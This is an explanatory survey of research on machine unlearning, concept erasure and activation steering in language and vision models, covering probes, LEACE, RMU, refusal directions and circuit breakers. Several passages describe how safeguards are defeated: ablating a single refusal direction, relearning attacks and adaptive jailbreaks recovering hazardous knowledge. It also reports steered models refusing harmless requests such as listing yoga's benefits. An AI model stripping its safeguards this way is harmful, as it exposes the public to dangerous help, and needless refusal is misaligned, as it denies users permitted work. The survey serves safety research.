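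A low CKA score shows that an unlearned model differs from the retrained ones, but damage can cause that difference as well as leftover knowledge. The method with the lowest score, 0.017, badly damaged the classifier, cutting its accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep to 27.55%. Another method, Amnesiac, scored 0.087 but was the only one of four whose forgotten class did not come back after brief further training. Yong and colleagues limit their conclusions to the removal of whole classes from image classifiers. Retraining ten of these classifiers for comparison took about an hour on one graphics processor, but doing the same with a large language model would be impractical.

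### Why a language model's output can hide what its hidden state contains

Language models have the same two parts, a backbone and a linear decoder. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use C for the context, which is the prompt and the answer so far. The backbone turns C into a hidden state R, and the decoder, with weights W and offsets b, turns R into a score for every token in the vocabulary, V = WR + b. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token, Z, from them. S is the sensitive content of the correct answer, such as the year of an event.

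The argument relies on the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the output. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the space of hidden states. Moving R one unit along v changes the scores by Wv. If the entries of Wv are all equal, the output stays the same however far R moves along v. The paper calls v "ε-insensitive" if every entry of Wv is within ε of some common value λ.

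Suppose the hidden state's average position along v depends on the sensitive content. Call that position μ_S, and let the random variation around it have variance τ². The theorem then gives two bounds on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

The first line gives an upper bound on what the output reveals about S once the prompt is known, and the second gives a lower bound on what the hidden state contains about S. N(μ_S) measures the spread of μ_S and equals the variance for a normal distribution. With a variance of 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output reveals at most 0.0006 bits about S, while the hidden state contains at least 1.16 bits. The decoder's insensitivity, ε, appears only in the first line, so a developer could drive the output leak to zero by adjusting W without changing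 the second bound, which depends on the backbone.

Yong and colleagues prove a simpler result of the same kind. They start with a retrained model and add a fixed vector z₀ to its hidden state for every input in the forget set. The head's weights W map z₀ to zero (Wz₀ = 0), so the new model gives exactly the same outputs as the retrained model on all the data, but a linear probe can tell the two apart.

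Both results prove that a model's outputs can show no trace of an answer while its hidden states still do. They don't prove that real unlearning methods create such models. The theorem's second bound also has a weakness similar to the problem with probes. Each question has one correct answer, so a hidden state that only records which question the user asked determines S, even in a model that never learned the answer. Under a mutual information measure, that model would count as knowing the answer. Showing that the answer is still in the model requires extracting it.

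### Answers read from the hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to do this with generative probes. For each layer of an unlearned model they trained a new decoder on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers, using that layer's hidden states as input. They then had the decoder write free-form answers to the other 20%. They did this on three standard benchmarks:

- TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, and the forget set in this test was 400 questions about 20 of them. Almost every method left more recoverable information in the hidden layers than appeared in the model's answers.
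- MUSE-News tests whether a model can continue news articles word for word and answer questions about them. All the methods looked successful on the word-for-word test, but the probes recovered significant amounts of the text from several layers.
- WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, and the researchers used its biology questions. Three methods scored almost zero at the output, while probes on their hidden layers still produced substantial sensitive content.

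One question in MUSE-News is in which year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with a method called NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe on its layer 28 gave 2005. After unlearning with two other methods, the model answered 2001 and 2000, but the probe gave 2005 in both cases.

The WMDP results also show that the type of probe matters, so a failed linear probe is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed. A method called RMU, which pushes hidden states towards random targets, had the lowest score on the multiple-choice version of the test, 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods. It had also held up well against linear probes in earlier work. But it did much worse than those two methods under generative probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can fail a multiple-choice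 question if unlearning upsets the ranking of a few options at one position, even though the answer remains in the hidden state.

A successful generative probe does not prove that the knowledge is still in the model, because Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report probing, for comparison, a model retrained without the forget set. The probe's decoder also has over 100 million weights for a model like LLaMA2-7B, which they used for MUSE-News, and it trains on answers from the same forget set. The decoder may therefore learn some of the knowledge it is meant to detect, particularly on TOFU if questions about the same author appeared in both its training and test sets.

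A model that never learned the facts in TOFU's forget set would still score well above zero on them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on TOFU without the forget set and found that a considerable share of its answers still contained the supposedly missing information. The retained and forgotten authors are similar enough for the model to guess, sometimes even on questions that seem hard to answer without the facts. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that probes could still decode the target knowledge from the middle layers of unlearned models with about 67% to 68% accuracy, compared with a peak above 76% in the original. Interpreting that result also requires knowing what a model without the knowledge would score.

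### Tests with the baseline built in

One way around the problem is to transplant a hidden state from one model to another and see whether the answer goes with it. *TULIP* (2026) ran a question through a model that had never been trained on the relevant facts, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the corresponding state from a model trained on them, and let the remaining layers finish. The first model then produced the answer. Its later layers could not have supplied the fact, so the transplanted state must have contained it. The answer was already complete at an intermediate layer, and the later layers only turned it into words. An unlearning method that changes only those later layers would leave the fact in place.

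Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use transplants to score how completely unlearning has erased a fact. They first replace the hidden state at one layer of a full model, which knows the facts, with that of a retrained model. Suppose this lowers the log-probability of the correct name by 2.0, which is the drop expected from complete removal at this layer. They then repeat the transplant from the unlearned model. If the drop is only 0.5, the layer's erasure ratio is 0.5/2.0, or 25%, and the full model can still use most of what the unlearned model contains there. The final score averages these ratios over the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to layers where the first drop was larger. It runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for erasure that matches the retrained model.

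The score gives reasonable results when the right answer is known. Models that had seen half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the score could separate 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.971, while the word-overlap score ROUGE, applied to the models' answers, reached 0.722. One drawback is that the method requires a retrained model, which is easy to produce when the facts came from a small fine-tuning set like TOFU but impractical when they came from the original training data.

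### Output and interior change at different speeds

Ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt at unlearning, can also make a model stop producing something it still represents internally. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models had used the other three forms about half the time before fine-tuning, and soon almost stopped using them. But for orders of magnitude more training steps, the hidden states still represented the dropped and kept forms as equivalent, and the models could still use a dropped form in their input to predict what came next.

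The dropped forms never appeared in the new data, so nothing in training pushed the model to change how it represented them. Their representations eventually decayed because random noise built up in the weights. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, roughly doubles the time until the output changes but quadruples the time until the representation decays. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation between output and representation in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

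Output scores can mislead in the other direction too, since a model that has stopped working may or may not have lost what it knew. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sent a model with 6 billion parameters 100 unlearning requests in a row. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1% at a low learning rate and to almost zero at a higher one. Accuracy on other material collapsed in both cases, so the model's answers were useless either way. But its hidden states had moved about twelve times further from the original at the higher rate, and only the model trained at the lower rate recovered after brief retraining. One other method seemed to remove the target knowledge for good without a general collapse, although it lowered accuracy on the retain set by 10 to 14 points. The researchers tested that method by retraining on unrelated data or on half of the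 retain set, not on the forgotten material itself.

Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough where an adversary can see only outputs. The owner of a hosted chatbot could reasonably take that view, provided the tests go beyond one answer per question. On MUSE-News, NPO cut the share of correct keywords in a single answer from 63.7% to 41.3%. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and scored the worst leak, the unlearned model reached 90.9% and the original 96.4%. Some of those hits must be luck, since 64 guesses at a year will often include the right one. Even so, a patient user could get nearly as much out of the unlearned model as out of the original, without seeing its hidden states.

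## Can a chosen piece of information be erased from a representation?

A clinic that stores patients' messages as vectors might want to remove one fact from them, such as whether a patient is pregnant. Concept erasure transforms a representation so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from it. The clinic could apply it to its existing vectors without retraining the encoder, and would hope that its triage tool and search box still work as well as before. Researchers have an exact solution for linear predictors but much weaker ones for all others.

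### The linear case

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at an attribute if and only if every class has the same mean vector. The result holds for all convex losses, including squared error and logistic loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the average penalty for several predictions is never lower than the penalty for their average.

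One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on the class is at least the loss at that output. If all the class means coincide, that output is the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always gives it does at least as well as the linear one.

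Suppose each patient's vector is a single number x. Two patients in group 1 have the values −2 and 2, and two in group 0 have −1 and 1, so both means are 0. Giving every patient a 50% chance of being in group 1 produces an average loss of 0.693, and logistic regression can only lower that by finding a better weight on x than 0. A weight of 1 raises the loss to 0.970, because the prediction for the patient at −2 gets worse by more than the prediction for the patient at 2 improves. Every other nonzero weight raises it too, so logistic regression keeps the weight at 0 and predicts 50% for everyone.

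However, the square of x is 4 for everyone in group 1 and 1 for everyone in group 0, so a predictor that can square its input separates them perfectly. Even a threshold, "group 1 if x is above 1.5", gets three of the four patients right. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss.

LEACE is also the name of the method that makes the class means equal. Its formula is

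r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

where E[X] is the mean vector. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. Of all the affine transformations (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that do this, LEACE moves the vectors least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no attribute it removes just one direction, out of 768 in many encoders.

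Belrose and colleagues tried it on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, erasing gender and then predicting each person's profession. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. For each profession, they also compared how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men in it. The average gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This matters for a shared representation because downstream developers routinely train new heads on it.

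Erasing a concept harms a model's performance more when the model uses that concept more. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

### Nonlinear attackers and related attributes

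He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested LEACE on four image encoders, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They measured how well predictors could recover the erased attribute by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 means guessing. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, where the class means no longer coincide exactly, a linear predictor scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

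Anyone with the erased vectors and some labelled examples can train such a network, so LEACE gives little privacy against a determined attacker. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless the method uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

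He and colleagues also found a problem that arises even with linear predictors. Their second test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore predict, with an AUROC of 0.886, which images show a tube, and no change to the vectors can prevent that.

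Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for those without, regardless of tubes. It then averages 0.88 over the images with tubes and 0.11 over the rest. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, and one could equalize them by subtracting 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. But a treated patient with a collapsed lung now scores 0.23, not far above the 0 of a healthy, untreated patient, so the predictor will miss more of these treated patients. Among patients with a collapsed lung, one can also now tell from the score who has a tube (0.23) and who doesn't (1).

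He and colleagues prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. When the task and the attribute are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task must also leak the attribute linearly overall, among patients with the same diagnosis, or both. The refitted BERT classifier may have had the same problem, since LEACE equalised women's and men's vectors overall, while the gap compares women and men within a profession.

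Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the means separately within each diagnosis and leaves in whatever information the diagnosis itself reveals. The table gives AUROC scores for vectors from an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| What the predictor looks for | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
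| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The new method recovered most of what linear predictors had lost. It still leaked a lot of the information it was meant to erase, about as much as LEACE did. This evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were weakly associated, the improvement in the permitted task was not statistically significant across all pairs.

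The usual check would have missed the leak. An attacker who saw only the LEACE vectors scored 0.804 on tubes, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so a hospital comparing the two scores would have concluded that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. Another published defence for medical embeddings increased what a neural network could learn about tubes within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unprotected vectors.

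### A fair representation for every purpose

Task-conditional erasure requires knowing the task, but the makers of a shared representation often don't. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues proposed that a trusted party could clean the data once and let anyone build on the result. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) quotes Zemel and colleagues' claim that such a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

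Later researchers pursued this with adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to predict a person's group from the representation while the encoder learns to prevent accurate predictions. Zhao and Gordon (2019) report in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that Madras and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to several definitions of fairness and also trained the representation to keep enough information to reconstruct the input.

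If a discriminator or a linear probe fails to recover a piece of information from a representation, that is weak evidence that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that demographic attributes could still be recovered from representations of text after adversarial training.

Suppose, though, that the erasure worked perfectly. Every classifier built on the representation would then satisfy demographic parity, meaning that it gives positive decisions to both groups at the same rate. Zhao and Gordon proved that the two groups' error rates must in that case add up to at least the difference between their base rates, the shares of each group whose correct label is positive:

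Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

For example, suppose 30% of one group and 60% of the other would repay a loan, and a bank approves 40% of each. It must wrongly approve at least 10% of the first group and wrongly refuse at least 20% of the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%. Changing the approval rate for both groups could shift errors from one group to the other but could not lower this sum, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. If the approval rates differ slightly between the groups, the minimum sum falls by that difference.

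The bound is a poor guide to how much error actually increases. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from 1994 US census data whether an adult earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. With perfect parity, the error rates for men and women would therefore have to add up to at least 0.197, but the ordinary network's already added up to 0.275. Adversarial training cut the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the sum of errors only to 0.295. Stronger adversarial training reduced the difference only slightly more, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360. These errors are disagreements with the recorded labels, so some may be corrections if the labels reflect past discrimination.

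Lechner and colleagues raise a more serious objection to a representation meant for everyone. Suppose a bank's representation records whether an applicant owns a home. If half of each group owns homes, a rule that approves homeowners satisfies demographic parity. If everyone in one group and nobody in the other owns a home at another branch, the same rule approves only the first group. Any useful representation distinguishes some people from others, and for any such distinction there is a possible population in which it separates the groups completely. No useful representation can therefore guarantee parity for populations its designer hasn't seen.

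Holding the population fixed doesn't solve the problem for every definition of fairness. Equalised odds requires a classifier to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks on the same population, where success rates differ between the groups on at least one of them. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks while guaranteeing equalised odds for every classifier built on it. Roughly, if the representation allows a perfect loan classifier, someone can use that classifier to choose job applicants, and its error rates there may differ between the groups.

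This is a demanding standard, since it covers users who set out to discriminate. Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve demographic parity, and they attribute most of the published successes to that assumption. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more optimistic account of unknown tasks, describing representations that satisfy seven notions of group fairness exactly when those notions are compatible and approximately when they aren't. But even an approximate guarantee has to refer to some population, and the makers of a widely reused encoder can't know all the populations it will serve. A downstream developer usually knows both the population and the task, so this kind of fairness is easier to achieve in the product than in the shared encoder.

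### Scrambling the hidden states

The makers of a language model often want to remove a body of knowledge, for which no single yes-or-no label exists. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is an early method that acts on the activations. It appeared in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. Its loss has two parts:

L = E[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α·L_retain

The first part pushes the hidden state h(t) of each token t in the forget set towards c·u, a random vector u scaled by c, so that the later layers receive noise. The second part preserves performance on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two.

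Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that RMU at first seemed to resist linear probes and a standard automated jailbreak, but that more adaptive attacks later defeated it.

RMU also did a lot of damage to a newer model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 65.1% to 45.5%.

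RMU makes hidden states unusable for the model's own later layers, but its loss doesn't measure whether those states still contain the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues used generative probes to recover hazardous knowledge from hidden layers after RMU. They also found a related weakness on TOFU, where the leakage score over 64 sampled answers per question was 96.7 after RMU, higher than the original model's 84.3.

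### Tying the classifier to the features

An image classifier can seem to forget aeroplanes when only one row of its classification head has changed. Gao and colleagues prevent this by setting each row to the mean feature vector of its class and updating it as the features change. The network then has to change its aeroplane features to stop recognising aeroplanes.

They combined this class-mean classifier with several existing unlearning methods. The table shows percentage accuracy on one forgotten class of CIFAR-10. A linear probe on the retrained model scored 77.35% on that class.

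| Method | Model's own answers, ordinary head | Model's own answers, class-mean head | Linear probe, ordinary head | Linear probe, class-mean head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.00 | 80.70 | 92.49 | 85.71 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 54.50 | 67.09 | 68.02 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.78 | 74.79 | 60.68 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 12.91 | 85.29 | 31.16 |

Random labels did not make the network forget aeroplanes, and it still classified four out of five correctly. UNSIR worked much better. It trains the network on noise designed to maximise the error on the forgotten class, then uses retained data to restore accuracy on the other classes. Accuracy on those classes fell from 93.98% to 91.79%. The drop was larger on harder data, from 65.15% to 61.34% on the remaining classes when 20 of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes were removed.

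Gao and colleagues write that class-mean versions consistently left less information in the features than retraining did. Their table contradicts this for random labels, and in the test with 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, only UNSIR left less than retraining. The approach also needs a list of classes and a mean for each, which don't exist for a chatbot's knowledge of dangerous biology.

### Training against a probe

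PARS, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, revives adversarial training for language models. At several layers, a probe learns to reproduce the forget set from the hidden states, and the model learns to make even the best such probe fail. If θ stands for the model's weights and φ* for the best probes against them, the objective is

min over θ of L_forget + α·L_retain − β·L_probe(θ, φ*)

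The minus sign rewards the model when the probes do badly. L_probe is averaged over the probed layers and weighted by β.

Probes correctly answered the MUSE-News question about the stag party in models treated with other methods, but a probe at the same layer of the PARS model produced an irrelevant phrase about Silicon Valley.

The overall results are more modest. On MUSE-News, PARS cut word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.9, about as well as NPO, the method it builds on. After brief retraining on a small part of the forget set, recall rose to 26.8 with PARS and 41.5 with NPO. The leakage score over 64 sampled answers was 80.6 for PARS and 90.9 for NPO. Knowledge of the retained articles fell from 55.2 to 41.7 with PARS, but NPO alone caused almost the same loss.

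The paper overstates these gains. It describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but its results show the score falling from 26.7 to 13.0. It also says that word-for-word recall after retraining is 61% lower with PARS than with SAM, a version of NPO built to withstand retraining. The reported scores are 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, which is a 35% reduction.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues use a similar method, REPO, to make models less toxic. They pair each prompt with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They train a small discriminator to tell the two apart from the hidden state at each token, and train the model to make those states indistinguishable while staying close to its original behaviour on the harmless text. If the states that reach the output head are the same, the next-word probabilities are also the same. On GPT-2 Small, average toxicity after a toxic example fell to 0.096,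 compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.153 for RMU. The largest model they tested had 2 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

Both methods train against one kind of probe, so a stronger or different probe may still recover the information. Elazar and Goldberg found the same weakness in earlier adversarial training.

### Directions that retraining restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues ask why knowledge removed by unlearning comes back so easily. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly caused changes along those directions, and brief retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the many minor directions were more likely to last.

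Their simplified theory predicts how much of a change retraining will reverse along direction k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If c·T is 0.05, retraining reverses 99% of the change in a direction with a variance of 100, but only 5% in one with a variance of 1.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the mean and the leading directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts only on the remaining components. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which changes the output of the blocks thought to store facts. They also combined it with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

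To test for leftover knowledge, researchers made a model unlearn a set of questions, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The two parts shared as little information as possible, so any answers it recovered probably came from knowledge left in the model rather than from the retraining data. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions.

| Method | General knowledge | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining |
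|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

In the last row, biology accuracy is close to guessing even after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the drop comes from CIR, which lowered accuracy after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%. MCU lowered it another 3.3 points, but made little difference when added to RMU alone. MCU's effect also depends on how many directions it removes. Removing two left biology accuracy at 36.7% after retraining, worse than not using MCU, while removing between four and 32 gave 24% to 26%.

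Xiao and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the rise in accuracy during retraining, which can make a method look better if it removes less knowledge to begin with. On cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut this rise from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that improvement came from higher accuracy before retraining, 25.9% instead of 20.2%. Accuracy after retraining, which matters more to anyone publishing the weights, was 31.6% instead of 37.2%.

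## Can internal representations be steered or retrained so that harmful requests fail?

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge in a model and change what the model does with it. If the clinic deployed a chatbot, the chatbot would need information about lethal doses to warn patients, but it should not help anyone plan a poisoning. Developers usually train the model's outputs directly, using examples of refusals. They can instead target the activations that lead to the answer, either by altering them during each request or by retraining the model until harmful requests produce different activations.

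### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

*Representation Engineering* (2023) divides its methods into reading and control. Reading finds a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty or harm, and control moves the activations along that direction.

Reading a concept from a model's activations starts with pairs of prompts that differ in that concept and little else. Suppose one layer's activations consist of only two numbers, and a researcher records them at the last token of four prompts.

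| Harmful prompt | Activation | Harmless prompt | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison a dog? | (4, 4) | How do I wash a dog? | (1, 0) |
| How do I forge a prescription? | (2, 6) | How do I renew a prescription? | (−1, 2) |

The harmful prompts have a mean of (3, 5) and the harmless ones (0, 1), so the difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The researcher scores a prompt by multiplying its first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adding the results. The harmful prompts score 5.6 and 6.0, and the harmless ones 0.6 and 1.0. A new prompt at (2, 4) scores 4.4, which is above 3.3, the midpoint between the two groups' mean scores, so it counts as harmful.

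To control the model, the researcher adds r, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, usually multiplied by a number that sets the strength. At a strength of 1, the question about washing a dog moves from (1, 0) to (4, 4), where the question about poisoning one was. If the later layers received no other input, they would process both questions the same way.

The 2023 paper mostly used principal component analysis on the paired differences, with the difference of means as an alternative. The method typically needed only 5 to 128 examples. In one test, the researchers answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions by reading each model's internal representation of truthfulness. Average accuracy across three Llama 2 chat models was between 57% and 61%, compared with 32% under the standard evaluation. But the paper warns that a direction that works for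 reading a representation may not work for controlling the model.

### Refusal along one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and several token positions, and kept the most effective vector. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. After the researchers removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing, while their other abilities barely changed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that the direction is shared across architectures,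 in tests that included recurrent and state-space models as well as transformers, the design behind most chatbots.

If a behaviour depends so heavily on one direction, a developer can control it easily, but anyone with the weights can disable it just as easily. In practice, the attacker has the advantage. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models and found that suppressing refusal worked better than reducing either bias or false statements. They did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had shown that adding the refusal vector makes models refuse everything. Users of a hosted chatbot can't alter its activations, so the weakness matters most for models with open weights.

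*Minionese* (2026) summarises two findings from 2025 that complicated the earlier single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. These included dangerous prompts, incomplete prompts, requests the model couldn't fulfill, and harmless prompts that are often refused. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising correct and mistaken refusals together until both were close to their maximum. The choice of direction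 mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

In the example, adding (3, 4) to every activation raises every score by 5. The score for the question about washing a dog goes from 0.6 to 5.6, and the score for the one about poisoning a dog goes from 5.6 to 10.6. The gap between them is still 5, so the model refuses more readily but is no better at telling the two questions apart.

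An intervention has to depend on the input to make harmful requests fail more often while leaving harmless ones mostly alone. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) amplified the parts of six models that already respond to harmful words or push the answer towards refusal. Amplifying parts that barely respond to harmless requests should have little effect on those requests. The share of safe responses under an automated attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, and accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7%. Those benchmarks test ability at ordinary tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether the models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

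### Steering misses some inputs and changes other behaviour

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A lower probability doesn't always change the model's answer, and the researchers tested only one model, Llama 2 7B.

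Steering worked best when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. In the dog and prescription example, both pairs differ by (3, 4), so the average difference matches each pair exactly. If one pair differed by (3, 4) and the other by (3, −4), the average would be (3, 0), which fits neither well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that some behaviours have no single straight direction. The thesis also cites earlier evidence that strong steering makes text worse and that vectors transfer poorly to prompts unlike those that produced them.

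Steering also commonly affects behaviours other than the one targeted. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between long, explanatory answers and short ones.

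Steering one behaviour can change another partly because related behaviours share directions, but Ong and colleagues found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. Side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered, and similarity can't capture this because it is symmetric. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a steering vector is safe just because it points away from the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues instead modelled how a change spreads through the layers, and correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in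 68% to 78% of cases.

Some side effects fall on safety itself:

- Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination, the tendency to state false or unsupported things, shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another.
- *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering a model away from flattering agreement also cut its agreement with true statements by 20%. The paper suggests that the vector may overlap with refusal directions, but leaves this untested.
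- *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) covers steering during fine-tuning, which aims to stop the new data from instilling an unwanted trait. Steering against hallucination made harmful requests fail more often, and affected refusal more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was welcome, but it may only have offset damage that the fine-tuning data did to refusal.

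*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, each active only occasionally. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this with a supervised procedure for choosing the features, but even then, steering with sparse autoencoders only came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning. Steering takes little compute and is easy to reverse, which makes it useful for experiments, but a fixed vector is a poor safeguard for a public chatbot.

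### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrain the model instead of steering it. They argue that the internal states that produce a harmful answer don't depend on how an attacker words the request, so training that disrupts those states should stop the answer even under unforeseen attacks.

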